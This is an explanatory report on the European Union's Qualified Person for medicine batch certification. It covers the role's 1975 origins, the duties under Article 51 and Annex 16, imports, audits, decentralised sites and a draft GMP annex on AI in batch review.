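# The Qualified Person for medicine batch release in European law, and whether the model fits frontier AI releases

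## Why European law requires a named person to certify medicines

Under European Union law, a named individual called a Qualified Person (QP) must certify each batch of a medicine before the manufacturer or importer may release it for sale. The QP signs a register, open to government inspectors, to certify that the company made and checked the batch as the law and the medicine's official approval require. A company must have at least one QP at its disposal to hold a licence to make medicines in the EU or import them from outside it. The role dates from 1975 and now also covers veterinary medicines and medicines in clinical trials. A similar duty could apply to the release of a frontier AI model, meaning a general-purpose artificial intelligence model at or near the highest level of capability.

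The QP is a different person from the qualified person for pharmacovigilance, who monitors the side effects of medicines already in use and does not certify batches.

### What approval leaves open

A batch is a defined quantity of a medicine that a manufacturer makes in one process, or one series of processes, and expects to be uniform. All the tablets pressed from a single blend of powder could form one batch.

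A medicine needs a marketing authorisation, the official approval to sell it, before any batch goes on sale. Regulators grant one only after assessing the medicine's quality, safety and efficacy and finding that its benefits outweigh its risks. The Council of the EU's *Directive on the Union code relating to medicinal products for human use* (2026), the final compromise text of the EU's new medicines code, restates this principle. The authorisation fixes the medicine's composition, manufacturing process, tests and specifications (the limits that test results must meet).

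All of that concerns the medicine's design and doesn't show whether a particular batch matches it. An operator may have weighed an ingredient wrongly, a supplier may have sent impure material, or a packing machine may have put the right tablets into a box with the wrong strength printed on it. Many tests destroy the product, as when a laboratory dissolves a tablet to analyse it, so laboratories test only samples. A sample can miss contamination that affects only a few vials, so the rest of the assurance has to come from records of how staff made the batch.

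The first European medicines law, Directive 65/65/EEC of 1965 (reprinted in the Commission of the European Communities' *The Rules Governing Medicaments in the European Community*, 1978), barred companies from selling any branded, ready-packed medicine without an authorisation. Under Article 8, the authorisation holder also had to prove that it had carried out the finished-product controls described in its application. If it had not, the authorities had to suspend or revoke the authorisation. Article 13 required a batch number on the packaging, which lets a company trace and withdraw one faulty batch without withdrawing the others.

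The manufacturer needs a licence of its own, called the manufacturing authorisation. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), or the 2001 Directive, contains the current rules for human medicines. It requires this licence for complete or partial manufacture, packaging and imports from outside the EU, and a company needs it even if it makes medicines only for export. Pharmacists who prepare medicines solely for their own retail customers are exempt. Before issuing the licence, the competent authority, which is the national regulator that licenses and inspects medicine manufacturers, must send its agents to check that the details in the application are accurate. The licence covers only the premises and products specified in the application.

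A licence holder must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), the binding principles and detailed guidelines for making medicines to a consistent quality. It does so through a pharmaceutical quality system, the procedures, records, audits and checks it uses to control quality. The QP relies heavily on that system because nobody can personally watch a batch from raw material to sealed box.

### From the company's proof to a person's signature

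Under the 1965 directive, the company supplied the proof of testing. The Council of the European Communities' *Second Council Directive of 20 May 1975* (1975), numbered 75/319/EEC, created the QP, and its recitals (the opening paragraphs in which EU lawmakers state their reasons) give two grounds. First, the Council wanted medicines to move more easily between member states, without one state repeating controls that another had already carried out, and it thought this required common minimum requirements for manufacture and import. Second, it wanted someone with minimum qualifications to supervise and control manufacture in every member state.

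Under the articles, an applicant for a manufacturing authorisation had to have the services of at least one QP, and a holder had to keep those services "permanently and continuously" at its disposal. A holder who met the qualification requirements could act as the QP. The QP had to ensure that each batch complied with national law and with its marketing authorisation, and to certify this in a register that the company kept for at least five years.

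The QP also had to ensure that medicines from outside the Community underwent a full set of laboratory tests in the importing country. Medicines made inside the Community did not need these import tests. Once an imported batch had been tested in one member state, it could enter another without being tested again, provided that it came with control reports signed by the QP. The second state therefore relied on an identifiable professional, whose minimum qualifications all the states had agreed on, instead of requiring its own laboratory analysis.

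The recitals do not explain why the signatory had to be an individual, when the Council could have let a company's quality department sign. The clearest answer comes from a much later paper, Renger and Schmidt's *The Role of the Qualified Person in European Pharmaceutical Regulations* (2010), which argues that a single, individually responsible person gives the authorities "a perfect recourse within a short timeframe" when something is wrong with a batch. The regulator knows at once whom to call and who is accountable. This is a practitioners' interpretation. Renger chaired the advisory board of the European QP Association at the time, and the article cites no record of the 1975 negotiations.

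The 1975 text does fit their account, though. A company had to inform the authority immediately if it replaced its QP unexpectedly, and the register had to remain available to the authority's agents. A regulator that cared only whether the tests had been done would have had little use for either rule. The QP was also responsible "without prejudice to" the relationship with the company, so the duty was the QP's own as well as part of the job.

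In the same directive, the Council also required the experts who prepared the scientific part of a marketing authorisation application, such as the analyst, the pharmacologist and the clinician, to sign their reports. The Council evidently trusted personal signatures by qualified people, for both approval and production. The company kept its own duties, including giving the QP the facilities that the work required.

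In 2001 the European Parliament and the Council merged the accumulated directives into one code. Its first recital lists both the 1965 directive and Directive 75/319/EEC among its sources. The code left the QP's role almost unchanged, and the article that requires a company to have a QP barely differs from the 1975 version. By then the rules covered more products. The Council had at first excluded vaccines, serums, blood products, radioactive medicines and homeopathic products because it considered the rules inadequate for them, but it brought most of these in with further directives in 1989. A 2011 amendment against falsified medicines also required QPs to ensure that packs intended for the EU market carry the required safety features.

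Free circulation still has limits. For certain vaccines and blood products, the QP's certification is necessary but may not be enough. Article 114 of the 2001 Directive allows a state to demand samples of each batch for examination in an official laboratory before release, unless another member state's authority has already examined and passed that batch.

The United Kingdom, which left the EU in 2020, still requires QPs. Its rules are no longer EU law, but they come from the same 1975 directive.

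### Directives, regulations and guidelines

The law on QPs has several layers, which do not all bind in the same way. A directive binds each member state to a result, but the state writes the rules into its own law, so they can vary. A QP in Germany, for example, answers to the German legislation that implements the 2001 Directive. Renger and Schmidt found that the basic role is the same everywhere, but that states differ in how they train and appoint QPs and in what they allow a QP to delegate.

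The EU could have removed that variation by turning the 2001 Directive into a regulation, but it chose to keep a directive. The Council of the EU gave three reasons in the compromise text of the new code: national authorities grant many marketing authorisations under national law, an evaluation had not shown that using a directive caused specific problems, and a 2019 consultation had found no support among member states for a regulation.

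An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, without national legislation. Two regulations govern QPs outside the ordinary market in human medicines. Regulation (EU) No 536/2014 covers medicines in clinical trials, and Regulation (EU) 2019/6 covers veterinary medicines. Both replaced directives and have applied since January 2022, so older accounts of the QP cite different texts for these products. The QP for a trial medicine, which often has no marketing authorisation yet, certifies the batch against GMP and the details approved for the trial.

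Under Article 47 of the European Parliament and Council's 2001 Directive, the Commission sets the principles of good manufacturing practice (GMP) in delegated acts, which are binding measures it adopts under powers given to it by the lawmakers. It also publishes detailed guidelines in line with those principles. Annex 16 of these guidelines covers certification by a Qualified Person and batch release. Its present version has been in force since April 2016.

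Annex 16 is therefore not legislation, and a QP who departs from it does not automatically break the law unless national law makes the guideline binding. It still has a strong indirect effect. Article 46 of the 2001 Directive obliges the manufacturer to comply with the principles and guidelines of GMP. Article 51 obliges the QP to ensure that the manufacturer made and checked each batch in compliance with national law, which includes the manufacturer's GMP obligation. Annex 16 is the obvious standard for inspectors to use when they judge whether a QP has met that duty. The introduction to the GMP guide accepts other methods that give at least equal assurance of quality, but a QP who uses one should expect to have to show that it does, so following Annex 16 will usually be easier.

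A guideline cannot waive certification or let someone who is not a QP carry it out, because the directive requires a QP to certify. Nor can it change a marketing authorisation. It may interpret what compliance means in a doubtful case, as Annex 16 does for some unexpected deviations (departures from the approved process, test method or procedure), but the courts ultimately decide whether that interpretation is right.

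It may seem odd that the core of so technical a job sits in directives and not in the technical guidelines. The reason is historical. As Renger and Schmidt point out, the QP is much older than any common European GMP, so the guidelines grew up around a role that already existed. (They give the founding directive's number as 75/318, which belongs to a companion directive on testing standards from the same day.)

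### The replacement of the 2001 Directive

A new directive will soon take over as the legal basis for QPs in human medicines. The Commission proposed it in April 2023 as part of a package that the Council of the EU's *pharma pack* timeline describes as the first major revision of EU pharmaceutical law since 2004. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in June 2025 and reached a deal with Parliament on 11 December 2025, announced the same day in the Council of the EU's *‘Pharma package’* (2025). National governments formally adopted the package in the Council in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU medicine rules promise access boost but raise industry tensions* (2026), and Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November.

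The New Directive is now law as Directive (EU) 2026/2649. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 3 December 2026, alongside a companion regulation, (EU) 2026/2648. Both enter into force on 23 December 2026, and most of their provisions apply from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) by EPTRI, a European research network for children's medicines. The interval gives national legislatures time to write the directive into national law. Before the adoption, the intellectual property firm D Young & Co put the period for doing so at 24 months from the directive's entry into force.

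Some provisions apply from 23 December 2026. Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica, que se aplicará en su mayoría* (2026) lists provisions on controlled test environments for novel products, a reward for developing priority antibiotics, tools against medicine shortages and the European Medicines Agency's cooperation with regulators abroad. None of these affects batch certification. The New Directive keeps the QP and changes some of the rules around the role, but for now QPs still certify human medicines under the 2001 Directive, as each member state has enacted it.

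## How a batch is certified, step by step

Suppose a company in Ireland makes a prescription tablet for high blood pressure, and blends, presses, tests and packs it for Irish pharmacies on one site. This is the simplest case, because a single QP can take responsibility for every stage. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) divides the release of a batch into three steps. Staff check how the company made and tested the batch, the QP certifies it, and the company transfers it to saleable stock.

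### From the packing line to saleable stock

Once a batch is packed, warehouse staff quarantine it. Under the European Commission's *Chapter 5* (2014), the part of the GMP guidelines on production, they should do this straight after processing, either physically or administratively. Physical quarantine can mean a locked cage, while administrative quarantine is usually a status in the warehouse's computer system that stops anyone from picking the pallets for an order.

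The batch in quarantine may be one of several finished batches packed from the same bulk of tablets. Companies often divide a bulk this way, and they normally give the bulk its own number, according to *Guidance on good manufacturing practice and good distribution practice* from the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The QP certifies the finished product in its final pack, so one bulk may need several certifications.

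By this point the operators have filled in the batch record, which they began when they weighed the first ingredient. The European Commission's *Chapter 1 Pharmaceutical Quality System* (2013) requires such records to demonstrate that staff took every step in the procedures and that the quantity and quality of the product were as expected. If 500,000 tablets went to the packing line and the record accounts for only 480,000, someone has to find out where the other 20,000 went, because they could be in another product's boxes. The production staff responsible review the record and sign it. A blank entry or a missing signature holds the batch until someone resolves it.

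Meanwhile the quality control laboratory tests samples of the finished tablets, having already tested the ingredients and packaging materials. Analysts check the tablets' identity, strength and purity and compare each result with the specification in the marketing authorisation. Their signed report goes into the batch's file. The company also keeps reference samples in the final pack, so that it can examine the product again if a complaint arrives a year later. (For some medicines the authorisation allows real-time release testing, in which measurements during manufacture take the place of certain tests on the finished product.)

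A result outside the specification starts an investigation, and if the investigators confirm the result, the QP does not certify the batch. Annex 16 lets the QP accept some unexpected process deviations, but only if the product still meets its registered specifications.

Quality assurance staff review the deviations. If a dryer ran two degrees too warm for ten minutes, for example, the company must record this, look for the root cause and correct it, and reach a conclusion about the batch in its report. Under Chapter 1 of the guidelines, investigators who suspect human error must take care that they haven't overlooked a fault in the process, the procedure or the system. They don't have to close every action before the batch can move on, since Annex 16 requires only that investigations be complete "to a sufficient level to support certification". The company would have to hold the batch until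 it knew whether the heat had damaged the tablets, but it probably wouldn't have to wait until the night shift had been retrained.

The file then goes to the QP, who checks it against the marketing authorisation. This check can catch problems that no laboratory test would reveal. For example, if the manufacturer has switched to a supplier of the active ingredient that the authorisation does not cover, the batch does not comply, even if the new material passes every test.

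In Annex 16 the European Commission lists three things that the QP must personally ensure before certifying. The company's manufacturing authorisation must permit the certification, the QP must have met any additional duties under national law, and the certification must go into the register. The annex then sets out 21 further points for which the QP is responsible but may delegate the work. Some concern the batch itself, such as complete records and test results within specification. Others concern the system around it:

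- whether auditors have visited the site that made the active substance, and whether their reports are available to the QP;
- whether the manufacturing and testing processes are still in their validated state, meaning the state in which the company showed that they work reliably;
- whether the company has evaluated the effect of any recent change;
- whether continuing stability tests, which track how the product ages, still support certification;
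- whether any open complaint, investigation or recall counts against the batch.

A complaint about last month's batch of tablets can therefore stop today's batch if the complaint points to a fault that both share. The QP stops a batch at this stage by declining to sign.

If satisfied, the QP certifies the batch by making the register entry. The annex also contains a short model batch certificate, which can travel with the goods or go to another site. It gives the product's name, strength, form and pack size, the batch number and the destination countries. It then states in one sentence that all manufacturing stages fully complied with EU GMP and with the marketing authorisation of each destination country, and ends with the QP's name, signature and the date. An inspector can see from the certificate who took responsibility and when, but would need the file behind it to judge how well the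 QP checked the batch.

The last step is to change the batch's status from quarantine to saleable stock. The QP's notice to the warehouse must be formal and unambiguous. Until it arrives, the safeguards stay in place, whether they are labels and a separate storage area or a validated computer system. A warehouse worker or a stock controller can change the status. Before certification, the company may ship the tablets under quarantine for storage at another site that the competent authority has approved for this purpose. The safeguards must continue there, and a written agreement must set out how staff there will learn of the QP's decision.

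### The duties in Article 51

Most of the detail above comes from guidelines. The legal duties are in Article 51 of the 2001 Directive, which requires each batch to comply with national law and the marketing authorisation. Under Annex 16, the relevant national law is that of the member state where the batch is certified, while the authorisation is the one for the country where the medicine will be sold. If the Irish factory packs some of its tablets for Germany, its QP has to check that batch against Irish law and the authorisation that applies in Germany.

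The QP must also ensure that packs carry any required safety features, which let a pharmacist verify that a pack is authentic, identify it and see whether anyone has tampered with it. Most prescription medicines need these features, including the tablets in the example.

Finally, the QP must certify each batch in the register. The directive requires the company to keep the register up to date as work proceeds, so a QP cannot leave the entries until the end of the month. The company must keep the register for at least five years, a minimum that dates from 1975, and national law may set a longer period. Batches for export also need certification, against GMP but not necessarily against an EU marketing authorisation.

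These duties concern only the batch. Under Annex 16, the company that holds the marketing authorisation has ultimate responsibility for the medicine's safety, quality and efficacy over its lifetime. If the blood-pressure tablet turns out to damage the liver even when the factory makes it perfectly, the fault lies in the approved product, and the QP's certification was still correct.

The New Directive will change little here. In Article 153 of the compromise text, the Council of the EU kept the same duties in almost the same words.

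### Confirmation, certification and release

People in the industry often say that a QP "released" a batch, and the guidelines use the word in more than one way. In Annex 16, "batch release" is the whole process from checking to transfer, while certification "represents the quality release of the batch". The batch gets saleable status after certification. The three acts below are easier to distinguish if "release" means only the last one.

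| Act | What it establishes | Who may perform it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | That one process or test met GMP and the relevant authorisation or agreement | A QP, usually at the site that did the work | Signed statement to the certifying QP |
| Certification | That the whole finished batch meets all requirements | A QP of the manufacturer or importer described in the marketing authorisation | Entry in the register |
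| Release to saleable stock | That the company may now sell or ship the batch | Staff whom the company authorises, after certification | Change of stock status |

The Irish factory needs no confirmation, because everything happens on its own site under one QP. If it sent the tablets to another EU company to be packed into blister strips, that company's QP would have to confirm the packing. The confirming QP would be responsible only for the packing, and the confirmation alone would not allow anyone to sell the tablets.

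A QP can delegate the signing of a confirmation or a certification only to another QP, according to the training guide *What are the Tasks and Functions of the Qualified Person (QP)?*. The rule for the final transfer is looser. The European Commission's *Annex 16 Certification by a Qualified Person and Batch Release* (2013), a draft of the present annex, would have let the QP, or another person after certification, assign the release status. The final version does not specify who does this and requires only that the transfer take account of the QP's certification. The looser rule makes sense because the warehouse worker who changes the status makes no judgement about quality.

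### Batches from outside the EU

Under Article 51, the QP must ensure that each batch imported from outside the EU undergoes further tests in a member state. These include a full qualitative analysis, which identifies what the product contains; a quantitative analysis of at least all the active substances, which measures how much of each is present; and any other test or check the marketing authorisation requires. The rule applies even if the product was originally made in the EU. If the Irish factory sent its tablets to India for packing and then brought them back, they would need the tests.

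The foreign manufacturer will normally have tested the batch already, so the importer repeats much of that work. The importer also has to decide where to take the samples. Sampling after arrival is safer because the samples have made the same journey as the batch. Annex 16 also permits sampling at the foreign factory, which is more convenient, but the factory might choose samples that are better than the rest of the batch, or the batch might overheat in a shipping container while the samples travel by air.

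The European Commission therefore attached conditions to sampling abroad. The importer must audit the factory's sampling, ship the samples under conditions equivalent to those of the batch, and compare samples taken at the factory with samples taken after importation in a scientific study. It must then continue to test some samples taken after importation, at random intervals. The MHRA Inspectorate's *Annex 16 QP certification and batch release* (2017), written by the UK medicines regulator when the UK still applied EU law, sensibly adds that the foreign manufacturer should not know in advance which batch the importer will pick for these checks.

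If a result is unexpected, the importer has to review whether it can keep relying on samples from that factory, and the supervising authority must be told. The MHRA Inspectorate also expected the investigation to cover other batches and products from the same factory, and whether medicine already on the market needed action.

When an importer receives several finished batches made from the same bulk, its QP may rely on the laboratory tests of the first finished batch to arrive, provided that the company has documented a risk-based justification. For each later batch, the QP still needs evidence that it is the right product, that the bulk and the finished packs stayed under the required conditions, and that nobody tampered with the consignment. The British inspectors' examples of such evidence include numbered seals that staff record at dispatch and arrival, photographs of the load and continuous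 temperature readings.

The EU waives the import tests for medicines from some countries. Article 51 allows this where the EU has made arrangements with the exporting country to ensure that the manufacturer follows GMP standards at least equivalent to the EU's, and that the required controls have been carried out in that country. These arrangements are usually mutual recognition agreements, such as those with Switzerland and Japan. The European Commission's *EudraLex Volume 4*, the collection of EU GMP texts, includes a standard batch certificate for use under them. Where the tests are waived, the QP may be free of responsibility for the import analysis, but must still certify the batch. To do so, the QP relies on controls in the exporting country and on the two governments' agreement that those controls are good enough.

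Inside the EU, the 1975 principle of testing once still holds, because every member state applies the same minimum requirements. If a laboratory in the Netherlands has tested an imported batch, the company can use the QP's signed control reports to sell it in Belgium without retesting it. The exemption covers only the tests, so the medicine still needs a marketing authorisation valid in Belgium.

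The exemption also does not cover new work on the product. Some traders buy medicine in one member state and repackage it for sale in another, where the price is higher. The competent authority of the destination market must approve the repackaging, and a QP must certify that it followed GMP and the relevant authorisation. That QP is responsible for the new box and leaflet, and the original certification still covers the medicine itself.

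### Medicines for clinical trials

The principles of Annex 16 also apply to medicines for clinical trials, unless the trial rules differ. The QP works from the clinical trial authorisation and the product specification file instead of a marketing authorisation. The file contains the instructions and specifications for making, packing and testing the trial product. It often changes as the developers learn more, so the QP must check that the batch matches the version that applies to the trial. The European Commission publishes a separate certificate template for trial batches.

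Regulation (EU) No 536/2014 requires the manufacturer of an imported trial medicine to have applied quality standards at least equivalent to the EU's but, unlike Article 51, it does not require a full analysis inside a member state. Trial batches sometimes contain only a few dozen vials, so a second full round of destructive tests could use up much of the supply.

The sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) must have both the QP's certification and approval for the trial before it supplies the medicine to patients.

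### Official testing of vaccines and blood products

For most medicines, no public official examines a batch before it goes on sale. The exceptions are the vaccines, other immunological products and blood products for which a member state may require official testing under Article 114 of the 2001 Directive. Official Medicines Control Laboratories, which are public institutes independent of the manufacturer, do this testing. They work as a network across Europe so that only one of them needs to test each batch.

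The Council of the EU's compromise text of the New Directive lists the immunological products open to this control: live vaccines, products for the primary immunisation of infants or other groups at risk, products for public immunisation programmes, and products that are new, use new or altered technology, or are new to the manufacturer. Control of the last group normally lasts only for a transitional period specified in the marketing authorisation.

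The only reason the text gives for this second check is "the interests of public health", but the list of products suggests why lawmakers wanted it. Many of these products go to healthy people, often children, and a public programme can give one batch to a great many of them within weeks. They are also biological products, which are harder to make uniformly than tablets. Annex 16 warns QPs that any departure from the approved process for a biological medicine can affect safety in unexpected ways.

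Official testing is in addition to the QP's certification. The official laboratory examines samples and the manufacturer's test documentation, but the QP remains responsible for the ingredients, the production records and the packaging. The laboratory's finding can still block a batch that the QP considers acceptable. A member state may also require the manufacturer to submit copies of all control reports signed by the QP.

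The extra check takes time, which matters for vaccines with a short shelf life. Under the compromise text, the laboratory must finish within 30 days of receiving both the samples and the manufacturer's documentation, or within 60 days if the examination requires it. The Council expects companies to make reasonable efforts to send samples when they begin their own tests, so the two sets of tests can run at the same time.

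## How a QP certifies work done by other people

Making a batch of tablets takes thousands of separate tasks. A chemist in another country distils a solvent, an operator weighs the ingredients, a cleaner washes the tablet press, and a driver shuts the lorry doors. The QP sees hardly any of this, and no one could see all of it in a factory that works three shifts. The certificate that the QP alone signs still covers every manufacturing stage.

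The law holds QPs responsible for work they did not witness. Otherwise, their signature would be worth very little. In Annex 16, the European Commission accepts that QPs will have to rely on the pharmaceutical quality system, provided they have "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded". QPs spend much of their working lives getting that assurance.

### What the QP must do in person

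Paragraph 1.6 of the annex reserves three tasks for the QP. They are mostly legal formalities, such as the register entry, and a QP could do all of them without looking at any test results.

The checks on whether the company made the medicine properly are all in paragraph 1.7, and the QP may delegate them to trained staff or outside firms. The paragraph's 21 points include a documented map of the supply chain, including the makers of the starting materials and any subcontractor that sterilises equipment. They also cover the risk that materials of animal origin carry diseases such as BSE, any commitments the company made to the regulator about manufacture or testing, and whether the site keeps up its self-inspection programme.

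The QP can delegate the checks that matter most to patients because specialists may be better at them. A microbiologist can probably judge a sterility test better than the QP can, and an experienced auditor knows where to look in a chemical plant. The QP cannot delegate the tasks in paragraph 1.6 because they concern a legal act that only the QP can perform.

A QP who delegates work is still responsible for it. Every QP who confirms or certifies must also have detailed knowledge of the steps concerned. For example, a QP who can't explain how tablets are coated shouldn't sign for the coating step. In the United Kingdom, where EU law no longer applies, the *QP Code of Practice* (2025) of the professional bodies for pharmacists, biologists and chemists warns that certifying without adequate oversight of the quality system may count as professional misconduct.

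### Audits

In an audit, auditors visit a factory, usually for a few days, question the staff and compare the records with what they see. The 2001 Directive requires the manufacturing authorisation holder to audit the makers and distributors of its active substances, but allows it to hire someone else for this. The Council of the EU kept both rules in the compromise text of the New Directive. The QP must have the audit reports but does not have to go on the visits.

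Companies often buy audits from specialist firms or share one report among several customers of the same supplier. This spares the supplier dozens of near-identical visits, but puts another party between the QP and the factory. The European Commission therefore set conditions in section 2 of Annex 16. The report must describe in detail the areas that the auditors examined, including the quality system and the production and testing procedures for the product supplied, so a one-page certificate that the supplier "passed" would not be enough. Someone must assess and approve the report in writing, and the QP must have access to the documents needed to review the outcome. If the outcome could be critical to product quality, the QP should know it before certifying the affected batches.

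Even a good audit report covers only a few days, so it is weak evidence about how the factory runs months later. Staff who know the date in advance can prepare for the visit, and falsified records are hard to spot in a few days, especially through an interpreter. The auditors may also review the factory's general procedures competently but never ask about the chemistry of the one substance the QP's company buys. Under the annex, the timing of the next audit depends on a risk assessment, so a QP who trusts an old report is relying on someone's judgement that little has changed since.

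### Agreements and confirmations

When one company does work for another, the GMP guidelines require a written agreement that sets out who does what. If several QPs share responsibility for a batch, all the parties must formally agree on a document that divides the responsibility between them and states who will assess the effect of any deviation. Probably the most common weakness is that each site assumes the other is monitoring the stability data.

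The confirmation that a QP at another site sends to the certifying QP can fit on one page. The model form in Annex 16 lists the product, manufacturing stage, batch number, site and applicable agreement, followed by one sentence of confirmation and the QP's name, signature and date. The batch record does not have to come with it, but the certifying QP must ensure that every necessary step took place under an accepted quality system.

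The confirming QP may never have seen the marketing authorisation. At a minimum, the confirmation covers GMP and the terms of the agreement, and the QP needs details of the authorisation only if the agreement makes that QP responsible for compliance with it. Suppose the regulator approves a tighter limit for moisture in the tablets, and the company that ordered the work updates its own files but forgets the agreement. The QP at the other site then truthfully confirms that the tablets meet the old limit, even though the batch does not comply with the new one.

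For complicated chains, the British *QP Code of Practice* suggests a direct agreement between the QPs, in addition to the one between their companies. This would at least make the two QPs discuss what each signature covers.

### Declarations about active substances

Before a medicine gets its marketing authorisation, a QP must sign a declaration that the maker of the active substance follows GMP. The declaration is based on an audit, normally carried out at the factory within the previous three years. If a company later adds a supplier, it needs a declaration for that supplier too. According to Ireland's medicines regulator, the HPRA (2026), the guidance on these declarations and audits last changed in April 2025.

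A declaration concerns a factory, so one document may support the certification of hundreds of batches. When several manufacturers in a chain depend on the same substance, one QP can sign for all of them if they have agreed to this in writing. The QP who certifies the finished medicine may therefore rely on a QP at another company, who relied on an auditor from a third.

Substances from outside the EU also need written confirmation from the exporting country's regulator that the factory follows standards at least equivalent to the EU's, that it faces regular and strict controls, including unannounced inspections, and that the EU will hear promptly of any failings. The Council of the EU kept this rule as Article 158 of the compromise text. The rule does not apply to countries whose whole system the Commission has assessed and listed, and a member state may waive it for a time if an EU authority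 has inspected the factory and found it compliant.

The full import analysis in Article 51 applies to finished medicines, not active substances. The tablet maker therefore tests an imported active substance as it would any other incoming ingredient, and the rest of the assurance comes from documents.

### Reading some of the records

The record of one batch can run to hundreds of pages. Trained reviewers go through it, and the QP typically reads their summary, looks closely at anything unusual and reads some records from start to finish. Annex 16 does not specify how many records the QP should read in full.

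Reading a sample is a good way to find habits and a poor way to find isolated acts. Suppose a site makes 200 batches a year and the QP reads 20 of the records in full, chosen at random. If operators have backdated entries in 4 of the 200, the QP has about a 65 per cent chance of picking none of the four. If they have done it in 40, the chance of missing them all falls below 1 per cent. (This assumes that the QP can recognise a backdated entry, which is generous.)

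QPs partly compensate for this by knowing the site. A QP who walks through the packing hall every week will notice that the experienced supervisor has left, or that a machine has been open since Monday, and will read the next few records more carefully. The British *QP Code of Practice* requires QPs to spend enough time at the factory to keep effective oversight. QPs who change employers should not certify anything until they know the new quality system, products and technology. Long familiarity also carries a risk, because people stop checking colleagues who have always been right.

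### An example across four countries

In another version of the blood-pressure tablet example, a factory in India makes the active substance, the Irish company presses the tablets, a laboratory in Germany tests them, and a company in Belgium packs and certifies them. In this version, the Irish factory and the German laboratory each have a QP who provides a confirmation.

| Stage | What the Belgian QP sees | What the Belgian QP takes on trust |
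|---|---|---|
| Active substance, India | Audit report, QP declaration, the Indian regulator's written confirmation, the supplier's test results | That the factory works between audits as it did in front of the auditors |
| Tablets, Ireland | The Irish QP's signed confirmation and any deviations reported under the agreement | The weighing, blending, pressing and cleaning, and the Irish QP's view of what was worth reporting |
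| Testing, Germany | The German QP's signed confirmation and the results | That the samples represent the batch and that the analysts reported every result |
| Packing, Belgium | The full packing record, the packing line and the people who ran it | Whatever operators did while the QP was elsewhere |

The Belgian QP has first-hand knowledge only of the packing and relies on documents for the other stages. The Belgian QP can ask the Irish QP for the whole batch record, and a careful one probably would for a new product or after a month with problems. Doing this routinely, however, would mean two QPs reading the same pages, which is the duplication that confirmations exist to avoid.

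As a result, some faults are more likely to be caught than others. If the Irish operators add too little of the active substance, the German laboratory should detect it. If they clean the press badly and leave traces of another medicine on it, the laboratory will probably miss the contamination, because it tests for what the specification lists. The Irish QP's confirmation is then the only real safeguard. If the Indian factory changes how it makes the active substance, the chain depends on the supplier telling its customers, as their agreement will normally require.

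A QP can always refuse to rely on work they consider unreliable. The annex sets out the right questions for the Belgian QP to ask, but they may not have time to ask all of them for every batch.

### Contract QPs and remote certification

A company's QP does not have to be an employee. Many small companies hire a contractor, who may serve several clients. The contractor has the same duties as any other QP but usually knows less about what happened between visits.

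The British *QP Code of Practice* is meant to close that gap, although it has no force in the EU. The contract QP and the company must sign a contract that sets out the QP's duties. The QP should spend enough time on site, be available to advise staff and attend regulatory inspections. The company must give the QP free access to people, premises, systems and documents, and must report relevant events that occurred in the QP's absence. This last duty is the hardest to check, because a QP who is told about six deviations has no simple way of learning about a seventh. The contract QP also depends on the company for income, which adds commercial pressure.

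A QP can now examine electronic records and sign the register from home. The British professional bodies accept this if the QP's responsibilities stay the same. The company must describe and control remote certification within its quality system. However, Annex 16 requires certification by a QP within the EU, and Article 151 of the Council of the EU's compromise text specifies a QP "residing and operating in the Union".

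European regulators are also considering remote and retrospective certification for medical gases such as hospital oxygen. According to *What triggers the recent Changes in EU GMP?*, they will look at both in the planned revision of Annex 6, the GMP guideline on these gases. The reasons for the review include experience from the COVID-19 pandemic and the question of whether a QP is available. Retrospective certification would keep a named person responsible, but the gas could be released before the QP signed. If the QP then found a fault, patients might already have breathed the gas.

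### Sites without a QP of their own

Some new treatments cannot be transported far. A hospital may need to finish making a cell therapy a few rooms away from the patient, because the cells survive for only hours outside controlled conditions. Giving every such hospital its own manufacturing authorisation and QP would be slow and expensive.

The New Directive will provide for central and decentralised sites. Under the compromise text, the central site holds the manufacturing authorisation and has the QP. A decentralised site carries out manufacturing or testing steps under that QP's responsibility. It must be in the EU, register with the national authority and name a local contact, but it does not need its own authorisation.

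Articles 151(3) and 153(4) give the central site's QP more responsibility than Annex 16 does. The QP must supervise the decentralised sites' compliance with GMP and the marketing authorisation, and must "conduct regular audits, including periodic on-site visits". The QP then confirms in writing that the company has verified each site's compliance. The QP must also send the local authority a yearly list of changes at the site and immediately report any change that might affect quality or safety.

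For ordinary suppliers, the QP only has to make sure that somebody competent has done the audit. Here the Council of the EU assigned the audits specifically to the QP, presumably because no QP at the hospital could send a confirmation. The wording doesn't make clear whether the QP may send a colleague. If not, the QP of a company with fifty hospitals would have to travel almost every week to visit each one once a year.

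The Council partly anticipated the workload. When the central site registers a decentralised site, it must prove that it has the resources for supervision, and those resources must match the number of sites and their activity. The QP must also have access to each site's premises, electronic systems and documents. The text does not define how often "periodic" is or limit the number of sites per QP. The HPRA reported in May 2026 that regulators were still working on questions and answers about decentralised manufacturing, which will probably have to address both points. In addition to the QP's checks, the authority where the hospital is located can inspect it.

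### Software and AI in batch review

Many factories have replaced paper batch records with electronic ones. A balance sends each weight directly to the record, and software compares it with the permitted range. Reviewers can then concentrate on the entries the software has flagged, a method known as review by exception. They have much less to read and so make fewer errors from fatigue, but a wrongly programmed limit can hide the same fault in every batch.

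Annex 11 of the GMP guidelines, which covers computerised systems, currently requires any system used to record certification to let only QPs certify, to identify who certified, and to use an electronic signature. *What triggers the recent Changes in EU GMP?* reports that the draft revision adds stricter requirements for managing such systems throughout their life. Regulators are also revising the chapter on documentation, including its rules on electronic records, signatures and data integrity.

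They have also drafted Annex 22, on artificial intelligence. According to the HPRA, the draft was published on 10 July 2025 and the consultation ended on 7 October 2025. An official of the European Medicines Agency said at an industry conference in April 2026 that regulators had received many comments on both annexes (Paris, 2026, *European GMP Regulations*). As of May 2026 the AI annex was still a draft, so QPs had no duty to follow it.

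For tasks that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft would permit only models that stop learning before use and always give the same output for the same input. It would confine generative AI, including large language models, to less critical work, with trained staff checking its output. A company could, for example, use a fixed image-recognition model to find broken tablets in blister packs if it first tested the model on independent images and showed that the model performed at least as well as the method it replaced.

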